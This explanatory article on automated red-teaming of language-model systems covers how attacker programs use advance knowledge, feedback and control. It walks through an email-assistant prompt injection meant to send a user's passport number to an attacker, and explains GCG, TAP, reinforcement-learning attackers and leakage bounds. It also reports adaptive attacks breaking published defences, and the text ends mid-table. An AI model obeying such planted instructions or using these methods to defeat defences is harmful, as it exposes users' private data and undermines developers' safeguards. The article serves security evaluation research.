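# What information automated red-teaming attackers may use about a target system, and why it matters

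## What the attacker in an automated test knows and what it observes

Automated red-teaming is the use of a program, now usually a language model, to search for inputs that make an AI system fail. The target is the system under test, which consists of a model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its tools, the code around it and any defences. The attacker is the program that writes the attacks. It tries a candidate input on the target, receives some feedback, revises the input and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

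People did this testing by hand first, and still do. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, describes how humans write an injection, submit it, and use the model's response to refine the next one. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind automated the process. The team found its first working attacks on Gemini by hand, but the models changed too fast and behaved too variably from run to run for manual testing to keep up. To automate the test, someone has to specify exactly what the attacker receives before its first attempt and after each one, which a human tester could leave vague.

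### One attempt on an email assistant

Suppose an assistant handles a user's email. Its developer has written a system prompt and given it two tools, one that fetches messages and one that sends them. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned a passport number. The attacker can only write one message in the inbox, and its goal is to make the assistant email that number to the attacker's address. An instruction planted in content that the target reads while working is called an indirect prompt injection. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini on a very similar case. The threat also exists outside tests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2025-32711, the identifier Microsoft issued for an injection attack delivered by email.

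An attempt begins when the attacker finishes a draft of its message. The test program places the draft in a simulated inbox and starts the assistant with a scripted request from a simulated user, such as to summarise the last email. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is not the attacker. The assistant processes its system prompt, its tool list, the conversation so far and the request, then calls the tool that fetches email, which returns the attacker's message.

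He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a framework for finding such attacks and training models against them, write the target's context at step $t$ as

$$H_t = (s, t_u, a_{1:t-1}, o_{1:t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the system prompt, $t_u$ the user's task, $a$ the target's actions so far and $o$ the tool results so far. The attacker's text turns one clean result $o_t$ into a contaminated one, $o'_t$, and from then on it sits in every later context. The model has no separate input for trusted text. As Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain, the software flattens the whole conversation into a single sequence of tokens, in which only marker tokens separate the user's request from the contents of an email.

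The assistant may now summarise the mail and ignore the instruction, or it may call the sending tool with the passport number in the body. A checker, which is ordinary program code, determines which of these happened. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the target calls the sending function with the attacker's address as recipient and the private data in the body; printing the text of such a call is not enough. A test may add a judge, a second language model that grades how close the attempt came. Hofer and colleagues use both. Their judge scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10 for how far it shows an intent to follow the planted instruction. They base their success figures on deterministic checks of the environment's state afterwards, so an attempt can score high with the judge and still fail.

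After each attempt, the attacker receives whatever the test's designer passes back and writes its next draft. A scenario pairs a user's task with a harmful outcome, and the attempt budget is the number of attempts the attacker gets at each scenario. Depending on the test, the attack success rate is either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within its budget.

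### Advance knowledge, feedback and control

Advance knowledge is what the attacker has before its first attempt. For an email assistant it can include any of the following.

- The system prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant, and they kept the prompt from the participants.
- The tool list. The same contest disclosed how the sending tool was structured but hid its name and the names of its arguments, and added a random suffix to the name so that guessing would not work. Hofer and colleagues assume an attacker with the full tool schemas.
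- The source code. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes an audit in which the evaluator gets the agent's whole repository, with its configuration, dependencies and documentation.
- The user's task. Hofer and colleagues separate an attacker that knows the exact task and optimises for it from one that has to write a single message to work across many tasks, which they call task-universal.
- The defences. The contest pointed participants to the public papers and write-ups on each defence, and to a classifier's checkpoint where one existed, but withheld the exact delimiters that one defence wrapped around untrusted text.
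- The model's weights.

Even test designers who give the attacker a lot of information usually withhold some. In the tests on Gemini, the attacker could know the user's request and the kind of data at stake, but never the passport number itself. It therefore had to find a message that would work on average across many possible secrets and conversations. Shi and colleagues had the attacker optimise its message on invented conversations, then measured how well it worked on others not used in the optimisation.

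Feedback is the information from one attempt that the attacker can use in the next. The most limited feedback is whether the attempt succeeded. The contest gave somewhat more: participants learned which objectives each email had met (whether the assistant retrieved it, whether it got past the defence, whether the tool call was right) but never saw the model's output. A score also indicates how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. The target's reply, its tool calls and its reasoning (the text that some models write before they act) provide still more information. After each attempt, Hofer and colleagues give the attacker the judge's score, the full reply and any tool calls.

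Unlike replies, token probabilities show how likely the target was to produce an output that it did not produce. For example, two drafts of an attack may both lead to the same harmless summary even though the second made the malicious call a hundred times more likely, and an attacker that sees only replies cannot tell them apart.

A score can also carry information that the attacker never sees directly. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, the judge reads the user's task and the attacker's intended tool calls before it grades the response. With such a judge, an attacker that lacks the user's task would still be guided by a score that depends on it.

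An attacker's control, meaning what it can change, is independent of what it knows and what it observes. *RedVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence against injections, assumes an attacker who has access to every parameter of the model, including those the defence adds, but can alter only the retrieved content, not the system prompt or the user's request. By contrast, the attacker in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) is the chat user, who can send any message over many turns but has no access to the weights or to the secret that the application's owner has put in the system prompt.

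Published threat models differ in how they separate what an attacker controls, knows and observes. Shi and colleagues come closest to a three-way split, with headings for control, knowledge and "access level", which covers what the attacker observes while it crafts its message. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists query access and control over data and code as attacker capabilities, and treats knowledge separately. Query access fits awkwardly under capabilities because it includes both permission to make attempts and the predictions that come back. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. It counts observation of the target's output as knowledge, which leaves no way to describe an attacker that has read all the documentation but gets only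 a yes or no from each attempt.

### Borderline cases

An attacker's access to gradients depends on a decision made before its first attempt, which is whether the designer gives it the model's weights. With the weights, it can compute gradients itself, and without them it can at best estimate them. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients at every step to find which token substitutions in its current message would make the wanted output more likely. Each new message needs a new computation, so gradients resemble feedback, although the designer never supplies them directly. Having the weights also makes a limit on attempts less restrictive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of model queries GCG needs to optimise a 20-token suffix at 256,000, from 500 steps of 512 queries each. An attacker with its own copy of the model can run all of these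 in private and use a single attempt on the live assistant.

An attacker can learn a withheld system prompt partway through a test. If the assistant quotes the prompt in attempt 3, the attacker goes into attempt 4 with the same text it would have had if the designer had supplied it. The headline result of *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* suggests that this is a realistic worry. An attack succeeds there when the exact secret appears in a response, but that secret is a planted synthetic string, so the result does not show how often whole prompts leak. "System prompt withheld" therefore describes only the start of a test, and how long it stays true depends on whether the attacker sees replies. Participants in the email contest saw none, so a prompt quoted in a reply would not have reached them.

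An attacker may also use information from earlier tests. Linear generation, one of the four attack methods in Shi and colleagues' suite, gives a model examples of previous successful attacks and has it adapt them to new scenarios, so feedback from one test becomes advance knowledge in the next. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies entirely on information gathered without querying the victim. It starts from attacks that people wrote for an online game and improves them using the internal activations of a surrogate model. The paper reports a success rate of 49.6% across five models, although two of the five had also served as surrogates. Such an attacker is usually described as having no knowledge of its target, but it draws on a good deal of knowledge about attacking language models. A test report that lists only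 what the attacker received during the test omits that knowledge.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box

Most papers reduce what the attacker knows and observes to one of three labels. At the extremes, a white-box attacker sees inside the system, and a black-box attacker only uses it from outside. But papers draw the lines between labels in different places, and some classify attackers by the feedback they receive while others classify them by what they know in advance.

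Li and colleagues define a grey-box attacker as one that cannot reach the model's parameters but can observe its responses or behaviour. Their black-box attacker has input access only, though they also list under black-box some methods that repeatedly query the model for guidance. *SoK* (2026), a study of robustness to jailbreaks, uses black-box for an attacker that observes responses, including refusals, and revises its prompt accordingly. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in a different survey whose title also begins with *SoK*, use grey-box to mean access to limited extra signals such as log probabilities, and Shi and colleagues use it in much the same way. Nasr and colleagues have no grey-box category, but split black-box into a version with the model's output scores and a version with generated text only. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's account of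 its own trained attacker, call the attacker's access black-box, although it often receives token log-likelihoods.

Other sources use "grey-box" to mean that the attacker has partial advance knowledge. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* applies the term to an attacker that knows the architecture but not the weights. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, include design information, logs and documentation in this partial knowledge. NIST, in the part of its taxonomy on predictive models, treats grey-box as a range that even includes an attacker that has the model and its parameters but lacks the training data.

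Three attackers on the email assistant show how far apart the labels fall.

| What the attacker has | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies only | *SoK* on jailbreaks; Shi and colleagues; Hong and colleagues; Nasr and colleagues | Li and colleagues | |
| Replies and token probabilities | Nasr and colleagues; Wallace and colleagues | Shi and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | |
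| Source code and tool list in advance, then replies only | Hofer and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | *AgentXploit* |

The last row causes the most trouble when comparing results on agents. Hofer and colleagues apply the labels to the model alone, so an attacker that knows every prompt template and tool schema is still black-box as long as it reaches the model through an interface that returns text. *AgentXploit* applies "white-box" to the software around the model. Both usages are reasonable, but a "black-box" success rate from the first and a "white-box" one from the second could come from attackers with almost the same information. Readers could see this only if each attacker's information were listed item by item.

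### Two senses of "adaptive"

"Adaptive" has a similar problem, which He and colleagues address in a footnote. They observe that machine-learning papers use the word for an attacker that knows the defence and designs around it, while security researchers use it for an attacker that refines its attack by interacting with the target repeatedly. They call the first defence-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive.

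Being defence-adaptive depends on advance knowledge and being iterative-adaptive depends on feedback, so an attacker can be one without the other. Suppose the email assistant has a filter that scans incoming messages. Someone who reads the filter's documentation and sends one carefully built message is defence-adaptive but not iterative-adaptive. A program that uses feedback to rewrite its message two hundred times, but has no information about the filter, is only iterative-adaptive. The participants in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest were both, since they knew how the defences worked and received feedback on every submission. NIST complicates this further by including knowledge of the defences in its definition of white-box.

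The same attack can count as adaptive in one sense of the word but not the other. In TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), one model rewrites candidate messages, another scores the results, and the search drops the weaker branches. He and colleagues use TAP as one of their iterative-adaptive tests. Nasr and colleagues list it among the generic attacks that researchers run at low computational budgets without fitting them to the defence, a practice they say is not adaptive. A developer who reports that a filter withstood "adaptive attacks" may therefore have shown only that it held against a search set up without information about the filter.

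## How the attacker's search uses each kind of information

An attacker that keeps rewriting its message is searching for the text most likely to make the target misbehave. Hofer and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. They write the target's input as

$$x = C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $x_{\text{fixed}}$ is the part the attacker cannot change (the system prompt, the tool definitions, the user's request), $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the text it inserts, and $C$ is the function that puts the inserted text in its place, such as the body of an email. The attacker wants some particular output $y^*$ and looks for the text that makes it most probable:

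$$x_{\text{adv}}^* = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_\theta\big(y^* \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. For the email assistant, $y^*$ could be the call that sends the passport number to the attacker's address.

The wanted output $y^*$ is only a proxy for success, which depends on what the assistant does. For their gradient-based attack, Hofer and colleagues set $y^*$ to a plain sentence in which the assistant agrees to carry out the attacker's goal. They did not use the exact tool call because a call in JSON format takes many tokens and a small syntax error breaks it. The plain sentence worked better in a small comparison.

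An attacker that does not know the user's task cannot fill in $x_{\text{fixed}}$. It has to collect $k$ plausible cases, each with its own context and wanted output, and look for one text that works across all of them:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^* = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_\theta\big(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

This is the universal version of the attack. Hofer and colleagues' gradient-based program minimises the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) instead of maximising this sum, which can rank messages differently. Suppose message A produces the wanted output with probability 0.9 on one task and 0.001 on another, while message B produces it with probability 0.4 on both. A has the higher sum (0.901 against 0.8), but B has the lower average loss because the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero.

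### What advance knowledge fixes and what feedback decides

What the attacker knows in advance determines which problem it has to solve. If it knows the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's task, it can write down $x_{\text{fixed}}$, but without the task it has to sum over guesses about the task. The tool list also constrains $y^*$, since the assistant can only call tools that it has. Documentation of a defence describes what $C$ does to the inserted text, such as wrapping it in delimiters.

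Advance knowledge also gives the search a starting point. Hofer and colleagues' language-model attacker begins with a catalogue of injection strategies, so its first draft is already a reasonable attack.

The attacker may not need some of this knowledge, though. Hofer and colleagues point out that the target's own context usually contains the tool-calling conventions and the state of the environment. An inserted instruction can therefore describe the goal in ordinary words and leave the model to find the right tool and fill in the arguments.

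Feedback gives the attacker evidence of how well each draft it has tried meets the objective, and some kinds of feedback give much better evidence than others. Suppose one draft succeeds 1% of the time and another 2%. An attacker that sees only success or failure needs about 1,200 attempts on each draft before the expected gap in their success rates reaches two standard errors. An attacker that sees the probability of the wanted output can compare the drafts after one reading of each, provided that this probability tracks real success.

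Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, a study of attacks on coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, keep the two kinds of information apart in their notation. They write attempt $k$ on case $i$ as

$$q_k = M(x_i, \mathcal{D}_{k-1}),$$

where $M$ is the attacker, $x_i$ is what it can see about the case in advance, and $\mathcal{D}_{k-1}$ is the feedback from all earlier attempts. Here $x_i$ stays the same throughout the search and $\mathcal{D}$ grows. The separation isn't perfect, because feedback can also change the objective: an attacker that learns a tool's name from a reply may pick a different $y^*$. But the notation makes it easy to say what a given test withholds. In their final evaluation, Mao and colleagues allow one attack per new case with no feedback, so the attacker has to work from $x_i$ and from what it learned on other cases.

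### Greedy coordinate gradient

GCG comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and researchers still use it as the standard attack for an attacker with the weights. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

where the probability of $y^*$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Zou and colleagues were attacking chatbots directly, and their $y^*$ was an opening phrase that agrees to the harmful request and repeats it. They avoided specifying a full answer because many different answers would count as success, and because they wanted one suffix that works for many requests. They avoided specifying only the first word because a suffix could then win by changing the subject to something harmless.

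Each round of the search has four steps.

1. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each token in the inserted text. This gives, for every position, an estimate of how much the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
2. At each position it shortlists the $k$ replacements with the best estimates.
3. It draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the shortlists and runs the model on each to compute the loss exactly.
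4. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and starts the next round.

The third step is necessary because the gradient is a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping one token for another. GCG therefore uses both the gradients and the exact probability of the wanted output, which require the weights when the search runs as designed. It does not use the target's reply.

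To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues start with one request, sum the gradients over all the current requests, and add another once the suffix works on all of them. The extra cases lengthen the search. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, a universal GCG run over 18 training cases took about 21.9 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.5 hours for a run on a single known task.

An attacker can also use advance knowledge to restrict its search. Hofer and colleagues place 15 optimised tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it. They reject any candidate that changes when the software converts it to text and back into tokens, and they allow only printable ASCII characters so that the message survives the formatting of tool results. An attacker unaware of that processing could find a message that works on its own copy of the model but is corrupted before it reaches the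 real one.

Gradients may be the least useful information the attack uses. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-based shortlists with random tokens and changed nothing else, the attack did about as well on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The random variant still computed exact losses from the model's probabilities, so the result is evidence against the usefulness of gradients but doesn't show how much the probabilities contribute.

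### Tree of attacks with pruning

TAP does without the weights. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built it on PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which a language model rewrites one attack over and over in a single chain. TAP runs many such chains at once. In each round:

1. the attacker model writes several variations of every surviving draft, with the history of past attempts in view;
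2. an evaluator model discards the unpromising variations before the target sees them;
3. the program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies;
4. if none has succeeded, the program keeps the highest-scoring drafts for the next round.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes the method more compactly as beam search, a search that carries a fixed number $W$ of best candidates from round to round. If $r(p)$ is the score of draft $p$ and $\mathcal{P}_{\text{valid}}$ the drafts that passed the first filter, the next beam is

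$$S_{t+1} = \text{TopK}_W(\mathcal{P}_{\text{valid}}^{(t)}; r).$$

TAP uses the score to decide which drafts to keep, a step ordinary code can handle. It gives the reply to the attacker model, which can work out from it why a draft failed. The assistant may have ignored the instruction, refused it, or tried to comply and used the wrong address, and a score of 3 could result from any of these. The first filter uses no feedback on the new drafts, because the evaluator judges them before the target has answered.

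Mehrotra and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time. Without pruning, which discards weak drafts, the success rate stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the number of queries nearly doubled. In their tests, then, pruning mainly saved queries.

For injections, Hofer and colleagues start TAP from 3 root drafts, write 3 variations of each surviving draft, keep at most 8, and stop at depth 5. This is roughly a hundred drafts, compared with 204,800 candidate evaluations in one of their GCG runs (800 steps of 256 candidates). TAP can work with so few because each draft is written by a language model that can already handle English and emails, while GCG changes one token at a time. In the universal version of TAP, the attacker sees only the mean score and success rate over the training tasks, so it can tell that a draft is weak but not where.

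Some newer searches use more of the transcript. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a search for harmful prompts against agents with tools. One model reads the records of a successful attack and a failed one and writes down why each succeeded or failed. A second model uses these notes to write the next prompt. The program also keeps a graph of how often each tool call succeeded or failed when it came after a given other call, and why. If reading a file and then posting it keeps producing a permission error, the next prompt can try a different route. An attacker that sees only the assistant's final reply may never learn of the error.

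### Reinforcement learning

GCG and TAP search for a text. Reinforcement learning searches for an attacker that writes good texts, by changing the attacker's own weights $\phi$. In the same notation as before, the objective is

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{i}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_{\text{adv}} \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x_i, \mathcal{D})}\big[R_i(x_{\text{adv}})\big],$$

where $i$ is a training case, $\pi_\phi$ is the attacker model, which writes its attack from its advance knowledge $x_i$ and the feedback $\mathcal{D}$ it has collected on that case, and $R_i$ is the reward. This averages over many cases as a universal attack does, but the trained attacker can write a different message for each one.

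Wallace and colleagues train GPT-Red, the attacker, together with a defender, the model it attacks. Each training round begins with a task, a place where the attack will go and a goal. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original content of the tool result or file it may alter. It tests drafts on the defender through a tool that can return the defender's transcript, token log-likelihoods and judges' comments, then submits one final attack when it stops searching or runs out of time. The training program discards the drafts. If the final attack breaks the rules, it gets zero reward. Otherwise, the program runs the attack, computes the reward and updates both models.

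The attacker therefore uses feedback in two ways. Within a round, it has the transcripts and log-likelihoods in its context and uses them to write the next draft, much as in TAP. Between rounds, its weights are updated using only the reward for the final attack. Training doesn't directly reward useful questions to the defender, but it can still reinforce asking them because they lead to better final attacks.

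A policy gradient is the basic method for turning rewards into weight changes. In the version in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the program samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If every answer fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. An attacker trained this way therefore can't improve until it sometimes succeeds, unless the reward distinguishes better failures from worse ones. Wallace and colleagues use such a graded reward for jailbreaks, based on how close the target's answer comes to a maximally harmful one.

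### How much information an attempt can carry

Information theory puts these signals on a common scale. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A success signal that is positive with probability $p$ carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.08. The rare success is worth 6.64 bits, but 99 times in 100 the attacker gets a failure it expected, worth 0.014. A signal with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and only when all the values are equally likely.

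| Signal | Condition | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1% of attempts succeed | 0.08 |
| Success or failure | half of attempts succeed | 1.00 |
| Four-level outcome, as in *T-MAP* | levels equally likely | 2.00 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | scores equally likely | 3.32 |
| The name of one tool out of 50 | tools equally likely | 5.64 |

Suppose an email attack must name the right one of 50 tools, and a message that does so works half the time. A blind guess then succeeds 1% of the time. Each attempt carries 0.08 bits of information, so 70 attempts carry about as much as the name of the tool. An attacker that works through the list repeatedly needs about 75 attempts on average for its first success, while one that knows the name in advance needs two.

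The 5.64 bits save attempts in this example because the tool's name is exactly what the attacker lacks. If the target can find the tool from a plain description, as Hofer and colleagues suggest it often can, the same information may save none. These figures are upper limits on what an attacker can learn from a signal, not predictions of how often the attacker will succeed.

A signal can also carry far less information than its maximum. Hofer and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with the checker's. On Qwen3-4B, the judge missed none of the real successes, but only 52.3% of the attacks it passed had worked, and its overall accuracy was 53.1%. Those figures imply that it passed about 98% of the attacks it saw, so its pass-or-fail verdict carried only about 0.02 bits of information about whether an attack had succeeded. The same calculation gives about 0.15 bits on GPT-5. The full ten-point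 score may have carried more, and the attacker also read the replies, but readers can't learn much about how informative the scores were from a test description that only mentions a "ten-level score". Despite the judge's weak verdicts on Qwen3-4B, TAP beat GCG on that model.

An attacker can succeed without learning anything from its attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker that ignores all feedback succeeds within 200 attempts in 87% of scenarios.

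Reinforcement learning is the best-known case in which counting bits wrongly predicts how much a model will learn. Thinking Machines estimate that training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits, assuming one bit per answer. At a 1% success rate, the total is closer to 26,000. When answers are thousands of tokens long, supervised training supplies perhaps a thousand times more bits per token processed, because it corrects the model on every token. Yet reinforcement learning on language models can produce large gains in as few as ten update steps, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay.

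The essay's explanation has two parts. First, nearly all the bits in a reward concern success at the task, while most of the bits in supervised training concern the wording of the text. As evidence, the essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers provides far more bits than rewarding them, but works less well. Second, the model starts close to its goal. A few bits about success can adjust a strong model, but they could not teach a model English. GPT-Red fits this explanation because Wallace and colleagues started it from GPT-5.5, which could already write injections.

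### Published bounds on leakage per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to turn such counts into a minimum number of attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They let $T$ be the property the attacker wants to find out, $Z$ what it observes from one query, and $I$ the mutual information between them, which is the number of bits that $Z$ reveals about $T$. Their main theorem holds that an attacker who accepts an error probability of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

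$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries.

The theorem can't be right as stated. Suppose $T$ is a fair coin flip and the target reveals the result when asked. Then $I$ is 1 bit, and one query determines $T$ with no error. But the theorem requires 6.64 queries for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and the number keeps growing as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

The mistake is in how Kaneko and Baldwin use Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty. For the coin, the inequality requires the attacker to collect at least $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits, or 0.92 at 1% error, which a single query provides. They replace this requirement with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which does not follow from the lines before it.

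The same paper contains a sounder bound. If $T$ is one of $K$ equally likely possibilities,

$$N \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}.$$

For one tool out of 50, with 1% error and 0.08 bits per query, this gives 57 queries. The shorter formula follows from this one when $K$ is large enough (above about 210 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$), so it holds for something like a hidden system prompt, but it is then very weak. For a prompt with 100 bits of uncertainty, the attacker must collect 98 bits under the longer formula but only 6.64 under the shorter one. The shorter formula leaves out the size of the secret, which matters far more than the tolerated error.

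*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) applies the inequality correctly, to limit an attacker's chance of reconstructing a user's prompt. Here $I$ is the total information leaked, and the chance of an exact guess is at most $(I+1)/\log_2 K$. This limit is loose. With $K = 50$ possibilities and no leakage, it is 18%, while a blind guess is right only 2% of the time.

In experiments that do not depend on the proof, Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models in up to three ways: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. They varied whether the attacker saw only the answer or also the token probabilities (which they call logits), the reasoning, or both. They estimated the leakage $I$ with a small trained network and plotted it against the number of queries each attack needed. For attacks that adapt to feedback, the number of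 queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage, with slopes between −0.97 and −1.03 on logarithmic scales. Attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only answers. Adding token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and adding the reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

That is decent evidence that richer feedback reduced the number of attempts these attacks needed. The contrast with non-adaptive attacks, whose slopes were mostly near zero, is weaker evidence than it seems, because those attackers ignored the token probabilities and so needed the same number of queries with or without them. Since the theorem fails, the slope of −1 is so far a pattern in seven models rather than an established general law. *Spore* (2026), on extracting private data from language models, already uses the formula as a theoretical limit. It bases its reference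 limit of 1.5 bits per query on observed results, so the attack's closeness to that limit does not test the theory.

Another difficulty is that the attacker's goal in the proof differs from its goal in the jailbreak experiments. In the proof, the attacker wins by inferring a fixed secret $T$, whereas in the experiments $T$ is whether the reply was harmful, and the attacker wins by getting a harmful reply. An attacker that sees every reply may know that all its attempts so far have failed and still not know what to write next. The sounder bound therefore suits the extraction of a system prompt, where the goal is to learn the text. For an injection that has to make an assistant send an email, the bound limits how fast the attacker can learn a hidden detail such as a tool's name, but it gives no minimum number of attempts if the attacker can succeed without that detail.

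## The case for giving the attacker the full design

Some researchers hold that a test should always let the attacker know how the defence works, because a system that relies on a secret design is no longer safe once the design leaks. The rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set it out for military ciphers in 1883. An enemy may capture the instructions for a cipher, so only the key, which users can change, should need to stay secret.

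Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker can only query the model, and they see no justification for testing against an attacker unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had tested against such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defences failed even then. They later discouraged others from citing that paper as a precedent.

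The view also rests on an argument about coverage. Let $\mathcal{A}_I$ be the set of attacks open to an attacker with information $I$, and $S(A)$ the success rate of attack $A$. More information can only add options, so if $I'$ includes everything in $I$,

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_I} S(A) \le \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{I'}} S(A).$$

A defence that withstands the best fully informed attack also withstands every less informed attacker, but the reverse does not follow. However, a test runs one particular attack program, which may not be the best possible, so a defence that survives a poor white-box attack may still fail against a good black-box one. In Hofer and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time with access to the weights, while TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time without it.

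### From image classifiers to agents

The rule became established in machine learning through work on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Their attacker had the network, its weights and the defence. If a defence used random numbers, the attacker knew their distribution but not the values drawn.

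Seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless. Some of these put a preprocessor $g$ in front of the classifier $f$ to clean up the image, and $g$ had no usable gradient. An attacker who knows about $g$ can exploit the fact that it barely changes the image. The attack runs the image through $g$ as normal, then ignores $g$ when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

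Each estimate is slightly wrong, but over many steps the estimates are good enough for the attack to work. With this and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks designed for them, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they selected. For each one, they read the paper, studied the source code, formed a hypothesis about the weak point and wrote an attack. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original evaluations.

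The original evaluators had built these defences and knew everything about them, so their attacks cannot have failed for lack of information. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adapting an attack always takes careful work on the particular defence and cannot be automated.

A defense can still work after its design is published. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on new attacks generated during training, kept 47% accuracy under attack in Athalye and colleagues' tests, and they did not dispute the claims made for it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up empirically, but it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not protect against other kinds of attack.

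Language-model researchers largely dropped these habits. Nasr and colleagues complain that most papers test a defence on a fixed list of known attack prompts or with a generic optimiser, which they consider worse than the practice of a decade earlier. The rule has since returned in work on agents. Hofer and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs as their reason for letting the attacker know the agent's design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker that knows any deployed defence and can optimise against it, but cannot change the model's weights or the code that enforces the defence.

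### Twelve defences attacked again

The most cited evidence for this view is *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They considered attackers with access to the model's weights, to its output probabilities, or only to its generated text, and gave them all a large amount of computing power. For each defence, they chose whichever of four attack methods they expected to work.

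- The gradient attack was GCG, which they used on one defence only.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model sent a message, saw the response and a score, and revised the message over five rounds, with 32 such sessions per case. The scores used the probability of the wanted text, so this attacker had more than replies to go on. It also received the method section of each defence's paper.
- In the search attack, a language model wrote eight new messages at a time from a sample of earlier ones, with the target's outputs and a critic model's score from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries per scenario. Against filters, it also saw the filter's confidence and verdict.
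- More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but did not know whether a defence was in place.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The "fixed attack" is a standard injection template from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. For defences tested on AgentDojo, the figures are shares of scenarios, and the target is Gemini 2.5 Pro except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

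| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% (search) |
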